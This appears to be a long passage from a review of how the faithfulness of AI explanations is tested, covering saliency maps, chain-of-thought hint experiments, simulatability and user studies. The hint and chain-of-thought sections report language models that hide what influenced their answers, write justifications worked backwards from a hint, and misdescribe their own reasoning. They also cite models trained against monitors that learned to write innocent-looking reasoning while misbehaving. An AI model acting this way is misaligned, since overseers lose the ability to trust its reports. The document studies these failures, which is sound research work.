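| Words removed, in order | None | First | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "miracle", "stunned", "cures" | 79% | 43% | 20% | 9% |
| "cures", "diabetes", "Doctors" | 79% | 60% | 67% | 75% |

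The first row is based on the word scores, and the second on the written explanation that the detector had recognised an exaggerated medical claim. The detector still gives a 75% probability after all the medical words are removed, so the written explanation fails the test.

The test works well here because this detector only adds up the contributions of individual words. Suppose instead that a neural network learned from headlines in which "miracle" and "cures" usually occurred together, and that it responds to either word. It gives a probability of 90% if at least one of them is present and 20% if both are missing. When a headline contains both, removing either one alone leaves the probability at 90%. Testing one word at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, and a correct explanation that named both would fail. Removing both words lowers the probability by 70 percentage points,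 but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the text. A seven-word headline has 21 pairs of words, and a 100-word article could have 4,950.

Removal can also create an input unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a network labels the barn photograph "flagpole" with 90% probability. A grey square over the weathervane lowers this to 40%, but a square of the same size over empty sky lowers it to 45%. Most of the drop then comes from the unfamiliar square, so it is only weak evidence that the weathervane mattered. Researchers can check for this by covering unimportant regions too. They can also fill the gap with realistic sky, though the result then depends on what they paint in.

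The deletion test is partly circular for some explanations. RISE makes its maps by hiding parts of a picture and recording the model's output, so a test that also hides parts of the picture largely repeats the measurements used to make the map.

Both problems recur when researchers delete steps from a language model's chain of thought. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which a model's chain for the square root of 144 included the step "144 = 12 × 12". When the researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. The model may not have used the step, or it may have had another way to reach the answer, such as memorisation. If deleting a step does change the answer, the step may have mattered, or the answer may have changed because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

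### Randomising the model's weights

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and redrawing the map after each step. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

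| Method | What it calculates | Map after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in each pixel would change the output | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | The same for regions of a late layer | Changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients combined with the pixel values | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Gradients that drop negative values on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |

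The last two methods failed because their maps still outlined the bird in a photograph when all the network's weights were random, so they couldn't help anyone find a fault in what the network had learned. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People find such maps convincing because they expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

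The methods in the third row are easy to misjudge, as a small example shows. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the ones belong to the stroke of a digit. If the learned weights are 0.5, −2, 1 and −1, multiplying weights by pixels gives scores of 0, 0, 1 and −1. With the random weights 3, 1, −0.7 and 0.9, the scores are 0, 0, −0.7 and 0.9. A map that shows only the size of the scores displays the stroke in both cases. The signs are reversed, but a viewer would see that only if the map used different colours for positive and negative scores.

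In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures, but guided backpropagation still produced maps that highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Methods that failed these tests had done well on other measures, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). But a failure may depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks trained to name one or the other. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network. One likely reason for failures on photographs is that a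 photograph of a single bird contains little else for a map to highlight, whatever the network has learned. Developers should therefore run the test on the kind of image they work with.

Passing a randomisation test is easier to over-interpret than failing one, because a map can change with the model's weights without showing which regions the model uses. For example, a program that used the weights as the starting number for a random pattern would produce a completely different map each time the weights were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier whose maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that they show the regions the model really uses, but that doesn't follow from the result.

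### Planting a hint

Researchers can test an explanation in words by adding something to the question that is likely to affect the model's answer. If the answer changes, they know the addition influenced it and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

Barez and colleagues describe how Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

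In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises this study and repeats its design on a larger scale.

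Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each one answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, and then had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought had depended on the hint and made this visible. The five hints that consist of text gave these results:

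| Hint | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

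The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained very little of the difference between models. Nearly 60% of the cases came from the last two hints, which models acknowledged most often, so a different mix of hints would have given a different average.

The rates depend heavily on the hints and on the rule for counting an acknowledgement, so a percentage means little without both. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A third study, by Chua and Evans, put the same model at 59%, according to Barez and colleagues. When Young searched for keywords first and used three other language models to judge the unclear cases, the overall rate rose to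 82.6%. For the professor's opinion it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, even if the chain of thought did not present that opinion as a reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is much stricter and accepts an acknowledgement only if a word that flags the problem and a reference to the hint occur in the same sentence.

A user who saw only the final answer would seldom learn about the hint. A rough keyword count found references to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so one would expect short replies that don't mention what influenced the choice. The gap is therefore weak evidence for Young's suggestion that models suppress the information.

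The test also needs hints that influence the model's answer, because otherwise there is no influence for the explanation to disclose. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that biased examples in the prompt had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of models trained without reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect this problem to grow as models become harder to mislead.

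### When the explanation leaves the hint out

Barez and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must identify every causally important factor. By this standard, a chain of thought that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a network computes many things at once and no short text can include them all. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete, but what it includes could still be true.

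Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the models omitted the hint by chance. They sampled 128 responses to each question from three small models and estimated the probability that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 responses would mention it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in data tags or visual markers, extra responses made little difference to the probability. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness when the hint is a professor's opinion is incompleteness.

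The 90% figure makes the argument look stronger than it is. If each response had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The model could evidently mention the hint, but someone who read only one explanation would still miss it nine times out of ten.

They also found that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint, so a chain that affects the answer may still mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that led to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

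Explanations can also omit things when no hint is involved. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the same kind of internal analysis showed that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This description does no harm to a user who only wants the sum, but it misleads one who wants to know when the model will make arithmetic mistakes.

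Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for spotting misbehaviour, and that on hard problems a model may need to write out the steps to reach an answer. Chains of thought are therefore still worth reading despite unexplained omissions, but those omissions are a good reason not to treat one as a full list of what influenced the model's answer.

### Predicting the model on altered inputs

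Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if it states the criteria the model used. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The pork belly question comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran the first such test of free-form explanations by language models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers to yes-or-no questions, generated related questions, and asked people which answer each explanation implied. They left out questions on which the explanation had no bearing. The remaining predictions matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. This match rate is a form of fidelity on altered inputs. Explanations that the models wrote before answering did no better overall than those they wrote afterwards.

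To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced a model to argue for the answer it had not chosen. Fidelity was 38.2% for these explanations, compared with 83.4% for the model's normal explanations on the same questions. But they didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

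Mayne and colleagues supply this comparison. A predictor, which is itself a language model, sees a question, the tested model's answer and an altered question. It predicts the answer to the altered question without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

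If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations mislead on balance.

The questions came from seven collections of real or realistic cases, such as patients who might have heart disease and employees who might resign. The altered question was another case from the same collection that differed in at most two features. This avoids the strange inputs that deletion can produce and also tests how features work in combination. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, self-explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 that have since been superseded. The normalised gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour.

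The gain averaged 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For 5–15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active intervention when the numbers were equal. A user who had read this would have expected the car to go straight on when the researchers swapped the sexes, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Some of these errors arise because models don't always answer the same question the same way, but this accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models that the team tested repeatedly.

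Better predictions don't prove that an explanation describes the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations achieved average gains of 28.0–33.2%, compared with 30.2–35.9% for the models' own. A model with no access to the first one's computation could therefore provide about nine tenths of the benefit. Both models have presumably learned that chest pain is relevant to heart disease, and an explanation that mentions it helps the predictor regardless of which model wrote it. The models' own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points across all five families, which suggests that they contain some information about the models' behaviour that another model's explanations lack.

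The size of the gain also depends on who makes the predictions and how researchers alter the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares seven ways of altering yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. The alteration that best revealed a benefit differed between the two models. On a subset of the questions, explanations raised people's accuracy by only 2 points but made them much more confident. The language model used in their place agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, so measuring the gain for a predictor model can't replace testing with human participants.

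### Checking the evidence behind a fact-checking explanation

In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) tested whether language models cite the correct evidence when they write fact-checking explanations. They took 100 political claims, each with a verdict and numbered passages of evidence, and had three models write explanations that cited the passages. They then hid every citation of one passage and asked people which sentences should cite it. If a sentence draws on the passage, readers should be able to restore the citation.

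The score, called F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the reader's chosen sentences that had cited the passage, and recall is the share of the citing sentences that the reader found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two sentences had cited the passage and a reader picks one of them and one sentence that had not, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. GPT-4 had the best average score, 0.74, when it also chose which passages to use, and scored 0.63 with passages that people had chosen.

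Because each person checked only one passage per explanation, Xing and colleagues had language models repeat the task for every passage. This reversed the ranking. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.67 with evidence chosen by people and 0.60 with evidence it had chosen itself. Even with a threshold F1 of just 0.6, only 31% of the explanations with human-chosen evidence counted as fully attributed, compared with 9% for machine-chosen evidence. With other judges, the 31% figure ranged from 19% to 66%. Low scores may also overstate the problem, since two passages can support the same sentence and a reader may reasonably pick a different one.

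This test checks an explanation against its sources, not against the detector. Xing and colleagues gave the writing model the verdict and prompted it to write a justification. If the headline detector had labelled the spice story "false" because of the word "miracle", a model prompted this way could still write an explanation with accurate references to clinical trials. The test also doesn't check whether the sources are correct.

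### What passing each test establishes

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The output depends on the named features, at least for the altered inputs | How the features work together, and whether the change came from an unnatural input |
| Weight randomisation | The map depends on what the network has learned | Whether the map shows the regions that mattered |
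| Planted hint | The explanation disclosed this influence | Whether it would disclose others, and whether its remaining steps played any part |
| Prediction on altered inputs | The explanation contains information about how the model treats similar cases | Whether the model used the stated reasons, and how it behaves in rare or very different cases |
| Citation recovery | Readers can match the statements to their sources | Whether the sources are right, and whether they influenced the verdict |

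An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their set-ups, and in 60% in one, so the chains had influenced the answer even though they didn't disclose the hint. The test should therefore suit the explanation's use. A doctor who wants to anticipate a model's next answer needs evidence from altered cases, while an auditor looking for a forbidden influence needs to plant that influence and check whether the explanation reveals it.

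Passing a test means less if the developers trained the model on it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that takes chains of thought in which a monitoring program missed the influence of a cue, rewrites them to mention the cue, and trains the model on the new versions. This might teach the model to disclose whatever influences it, or only to mention things that resemble planted cues. Testing the model with unfamiliar kinds of cue would help show which it learned. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless is riskier. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models trained this way learned to write innocent-looking chains of thought while continuing to misbehave.

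## Testing whether people understand the model

A person can read an explanation correctly and still not know what the model will do next. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) treats understanding the explanation and being able to predict the model as two kinds of understanding. For example, a doctor may see that blood pressure has the longest bar in a chart but not know what the model would predict for a patient with lower blood pressure.

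The review covers 82 studies in which people, mostly with medical training, used explanations of real AI models. Thirty-three of the studies assessed users' understanding, but 17 of those relied entirely on users' own reports, and only two used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, so their own ratings are much less reliable than a test.

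### The steps of a sound test

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a procedure that avoids several common mistakes. They tested 32 students on neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again.

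The test used different cases from the ones that were explained, because many explanations give away the output. The model got half of the test cases wrong, so anyone who always expected it to be right would score only 50%. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise a method whose explanations apply to only a few cases could look better than it is.

One weakness remains. Nobody went through the second round without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from seeing everything twice. A separate group without explanations solves this. For the invented headline detector, a sound test would have these steps:

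1. Assign people at random to a group with explanations or a group without.
2. Give both groups the same headlines to study, with the correct answers and the detector's labels. Only one group also gets explanations.
3. Take the study material away and ask everyone to predict the labels of new headlines, including plenty that the detector gets wrong.
4. Don't tell people whether their predictions were right until the test is over. Otherwise they can learn about the detector from the answers.
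5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately.
6. Record how long people spend on the study material and on each question.

Step 3 needs many model errors because people who trust every output of a nearly perfect model are almost always right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) makes this point about trust, and it applies equally to predictions. The extra errors distort overall fidelity, but researchers can correct this by weighting sensitivity and specificity by the model's accuracy in real use.

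An explanation may help simply by making people spend longer on the task. In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, 205 online workers used a tool that helps people spot coordinated misinformation campaigns. All received a technical description of the tool's statistics, and some also received a plain explanation of what those statistics meant. Those who received both were better at telling a coordinated web link from an uncoordinated one, but they also had more to read. The researchers couldn't tell active reading from a page left open in the background, so they couldn't rule out an effect of the extra time.

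Hase and Bansal used their procedure to test five explanation methods on two kinds of data, and only one of the ten combinations showed a clear benefit. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Even this result may be due to chance. If no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

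### Reading an explanation or remembering it

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the explanations during the test. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue for keeping them. They think people would need too many examples to memorise a model's behaviour, and would fall back on their own beliefs if they failed. But in real use, anyone who sees the explanation of an output normally sees the output too. Asking people to predict that output from its explanation therefore tests how well they read the explanation, and gives little evidence of whether they can predict what the model will do in the next case.

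In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 participants to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes, with and without an explanation on screen. Some had learned from a table of weights, others from rules in the form of a decision tree, and others from both. With the rules on screen, people predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. Without them, the score was 63.9% for each. People who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without the weights on screen.

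The choice of test can therefore determine which explanation scores higher. Rules scored 13 points higher than weights for mushrooms when the explanation was on screen, but weights scored 8 points higher for wines when people had to rely on memory. A designer should choose the test that matches how the explanation will be used, such as a reference sheet beside the screen or a training session beforehand. These scores probably overstate how well an average user would do, because they exclude 300 people who failed a short comprehension check.

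### Four things to measure

| Measure | Question about the headline detector | How to do well without understanding it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | Which label will this new headline get? | Judge the headline yourself and expect the detector to agree |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Would the spice headline keep its label without "stunned"? | Always answer "yes", if most changes make no difference |
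| Stating the model's limits | What kind of false headline will it miss? | Give an answer that fits any model, such as "unusual ones" |
| Rating one's own understanding | How well do you understand the detector, from 1 to 7? | Feel confident |

Researchers call the first two tasks forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Predicting the effect of a change requires knowing roughly how much each part of the input counts. "Stunned" has the second-highest score in the spice headline, but removing it leaves a total of +0.2, so the label stays "false". Someone who knew only that "stunned" was important might expect the label to change. Hase and Bansal chose changes that had a 50% chance of altering the output, so that people could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

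In a harder version of the test, people have to find a change to the input that alters the model's output. Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to do this by changing one attribute. For wines, people who had learned from weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, and those who had learned from rules only 26.8%. Some of these failures were due to the explanations, which only approximated the network, so a person could follow one exactly and still fail. A simulation of the participants' reasoning suggested that the thresholds in the explanations differed substantially from the network's own.

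Open-ended questions about a model's limits can reveal misunderstandings that a researcher didn't anticipate, but the answers are often vague. González and colleagues showed people explanations from two models and asked which would perform better and how the worse one would fail. When one model was very bad, people nearly always identified the better one, but about 70–80% of their descriptions of the failures were generic, such as saying the worse model was probably incorrect. Researchers therefore need to check the answers against a list of the model's real errors.

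Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the least reliable. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4, participants' accuracy in predicting the system's output changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there was no evidence that ratings predict accuracy. A combination of four explanation methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

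The misinformation study is a counterexample, because people who said they could make sense of the tool's results were also better at telling the links apart. But people with better mathematical skills gave higher ratings too, so ratings could show which users are more capable without showing which explanation is better.

Many studies still collect only ratings. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) conclude from a questionnaire that explanations made a model seem more predictable. All 20 participants saw explanations, and none had to predict an output. The chart-narration study by Truss and colleagues also measured only perceived understanding.

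A good prediction score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues ran two online experiments and a think-aloud study for *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). They found that people's results on prediction tasks did not indicate how they performed when making actual decisions with an AI system.

### When people's own beliefs do the work

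Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly, but people reject this argument more often than the same one about cats. In a prediction test, people may likewise assume the model will answer as they would, as in the image experiment by Yang and colleagues. An explanation method can then look good because people could have predicted the tested model without it.

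González and colleagues tested this with models that answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. One model was good at this. They trained another to follow a silly rule, which was to find the last word of the question and choose the first place where it occurs in the passage. Participants marked the words they expected the model to choose, and saw its real choice before the next question. The explanations highlighted the ten words with the highest scores, calculated either from plain gradients or from integrated gradients. Some passages contained an extra sentence of a kind that fools models but not people. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

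| | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Silly rule, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Silly rule, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

A team that tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients, but plain gradients were better by 9 to 11 points for the model that followed the silly rule. People who saw integrated gradients for the good model on ordinary passages marked the true answer 88% of the time, so they could have scored well just by answering the questions correctly. The order reversed only when the model behaved very differently from a person; adding a misleading sentence was not enough by itself.

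The test in which people chose between two models also gave reason for caution. When the alternative was the silly rule, people identified the good model from its explanations 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the alternative was a mediocre model, accuracy was 85% with gradients but fell to 52% with integrated gradients, close to guessing.

The experiment shows that the method that appears better can depend on which model the researchers explain, but not that plain gradients are better in general. The prediction test had only about ten people per condition. González and colleagues also left out each person's first 15 answers, and the full data suggest that people needed more practice with integrated gradients. Both methods may have helped partly by narrowing the choice from a whole passage to a few highlighted words.

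The simplest remedy is to include a model whose behaviour people would not expect. Another is to make prior knowledge useless. In a preliminary study with 24 students, Rawshan and colleagues replaced "poisonous" and "edible" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", and other researchers have invented medicines for aliens. This isolates what people learn from the explanation, but it removes the expectations that a doctor or fact-checker would bring to the task. Tools for experts therefore also need to be tested on realistic cases.

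### Explanations with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, whatever its content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes classic experiments in which Langer and colleagues found that people accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience is small. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a program that recommends food. The 30 participants received no explanation, a real one or an empty one, and the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference.

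A good placebo should look just like the real explanation. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), everyone saw a case's features, its SHAP scores and some performance figures, and judged how large the model's error was. Some people also saw a machine-written account of the case, and others saw an account of a different case as a placebo. Accuracy was 45.0% without an account, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. Average confidence was 3.81 without an account, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, though the increase with the wrong one just missed statistical significance.

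The right account could still have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect, because the margin of error allows for an accuracy anywhere from about 36% to 65%. But a team that measured only confidence and had no placebo group would probably have concluded that the accounts worked.

Explanations don't always raise trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust that people reported, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), total trust scores rose with every format of explanation, but ratings of understanding and predictability did not rise consistently. Trust and understanding can change independently, so a study has to measure them separately.

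### Learning the wrong thing about the world

Someone can predict a model correctly and still draw a false conclusion from its explanation. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* tested for this in its salary experiments. Participants imagined a friend, Tom, whose salary an AI system had predicted to be below £30,000. One group also read what would have changed the prediction, for instance that it would have been higher if Tom had owned an office plant. For each of nine factors, participants rated whether people with that factor earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

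In the first experiment, which had 93 participants, explanations made people more willing to recommend the factors. The researchers considered this sample too small, but a second experiment with 271 participants found the same effect. In the first experiment, the effect didn't appear for education and type of employer, perhaps because people already thought these affect salary.

In the second experiment, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not causes. Their recommendations were no higher than those of people who had seen only the prediction. They received a reminder of the note before answering, so the experiment doesn't show how long its effect would last. Such a note is very easy to add. A user test that asks only about the model would not detect this confusion of correlation with cause,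 since someone who recommends the plant may have understood the system perfectly.

### Intervals and house prices

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether counterfactual explanations work better with ranges than with single values. A point counterfactual might be that the AI would have predicted €50,000 less if a house had been 20 square metres smaller. An interval counterfactual would instead give a range, such as 18 to 24 square metres (the areas in both examples are invented). Each of the 236 participants saw point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation.

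In the first part, they saw the details of 20 houses with the AI's price for each and estimated the true price. People with interval explanations made significantly smaller errors than people without explanations, but people with point counterfactuals or SHAP scores did not. On the study's standardised scale, the improvement was about 0.16 with intervals, 0.12 with point counterfactuals and 0.10 with SHAP scores. The differences between the three were not significant, so the evidence that intervals are superior is not as clear as Röber and colleagues say.

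It is also doubtful whether this task measures understanding of the AI. Anyone could get a reasonable score by copying the AI's price, and people generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgement. The interval group later chose to rely on the AI more often than the group without explanations when it had full information about the houses. The interval group might therefore have made better estimates because it was more willing to follow the AI, rather than because it knew more about how the AI works.

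The second part came closer to a test of fidelity. Participants saw 20 houses without the AI's price or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the price the AI would give. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations helped people with the case they were looking at, but that little of this benefit carried over to new cases. But all participants saw the true price and the AI's price after each answer. This feedback gave the group without explanations a chance to learn about the AI too, which may have hidden a difference.

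### How many people a test needs

Small differences in understanding take large experiments to detect. In the fake-news study by Mohseni and colleagues, who asked each person four prediction questions, the best and worst groups with explanations scored about 62% and 55%. They don't make the following calculation, but a standard formula gives the number of answers per group needed to distinguish two such scores:

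n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true scores, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.62 and p₂ = 0.55, n is 7.84 × 0.4831/0.0049, or about 773. If each person answers four questions, each group needs 194 people. Mohseni and colleagues had about 40 people per group, which by the same formula gives only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of this size. When a study this small finds a significant difference, its estimate of that difference is likely to be too large.

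The formula assumes that answers are independent, but someone who has misunderstood the model will tend to get several questions wrong. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. If ρ is 0.2 and each person answers four questions, each group needs 310 people instead of 194. Asking each person 40 questions would only reduce this to 171, so after a certain point it is better to recruit more people than to ask more questions.

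Measuring specificity takes even more people. If one output in four is wrong, each person who answers four questions sees only one error. Distinguishing a specificity of 62% from 55% would then take about 773 people per group. This is a practical reason to include more errors in the test than users would meet in real life.

Many studies are far too small for this. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the healthcare review, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. If 16 people form two groups and answer 20 questions each, there are 160 answers per group. Even if those answers were independent, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more, such as 55% against 70%.

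## Whether people with explanations make better decisions

Someone who decides with a model's help can already see its output, so being able to predict it is of little use, and they need to know whether it is correct. The word scores might show a moderator exactly why the detector labelled the spice headline "false", but the moderator would still have to find out whether the spice does anything for diabetes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses the term "error verifiability" for how well a justification helps people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. An explanation can greatly improve people's predictions of a model but do little to help them spot its errors.

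### Four results to compare

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need to measure accuracy on the same cases for a person alone, the model alone, a person who sees the model's output, and a person who sees both the output and an explanation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines "augmentation" as a person with a model doing better than a person alone, and "synergy" as the two together doing better than either alone. Other researchers call synergy "complementary performance".

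Here is an invented example with 100 headlines, 80 of which the detector labels correctly. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise both rates by ten points:

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 70 |
| Model alone | 80 | 20 | 80 |
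| Both, without explanation | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| Both, with explanation | 72 | 14 | 78 |

With explanations, people make eight more correct decisions when the detector is right and two fewer when it is wrong. Their accuracy rises by six points, but they are no better at telling whether the detector is right, and they still do worse than the detector alone.

If the model's accuracy is a, and explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike by d, the team's accuracy changes by:

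a × d − (1 − a) × d = d(2a − 1)

Suppose an explanation makes people follow a model's advice more often when they choose between two options, regardless of whether the advice is right. On average, their accuracy will rise if the model is right more than half the time, stay the same if it is right half the time, and fall if it is right less often. With an accurate model, anything that makes people more compliant will therefore seem to help them make good decisions.

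### Models about as good as their users

Many early studies had the weakness that the model alone did better than people working with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites one in which people looked for deceptive hotel reviews. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In the first two, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. The model was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in a pilot were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The third task was 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the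 model scored 65% and people 67%.

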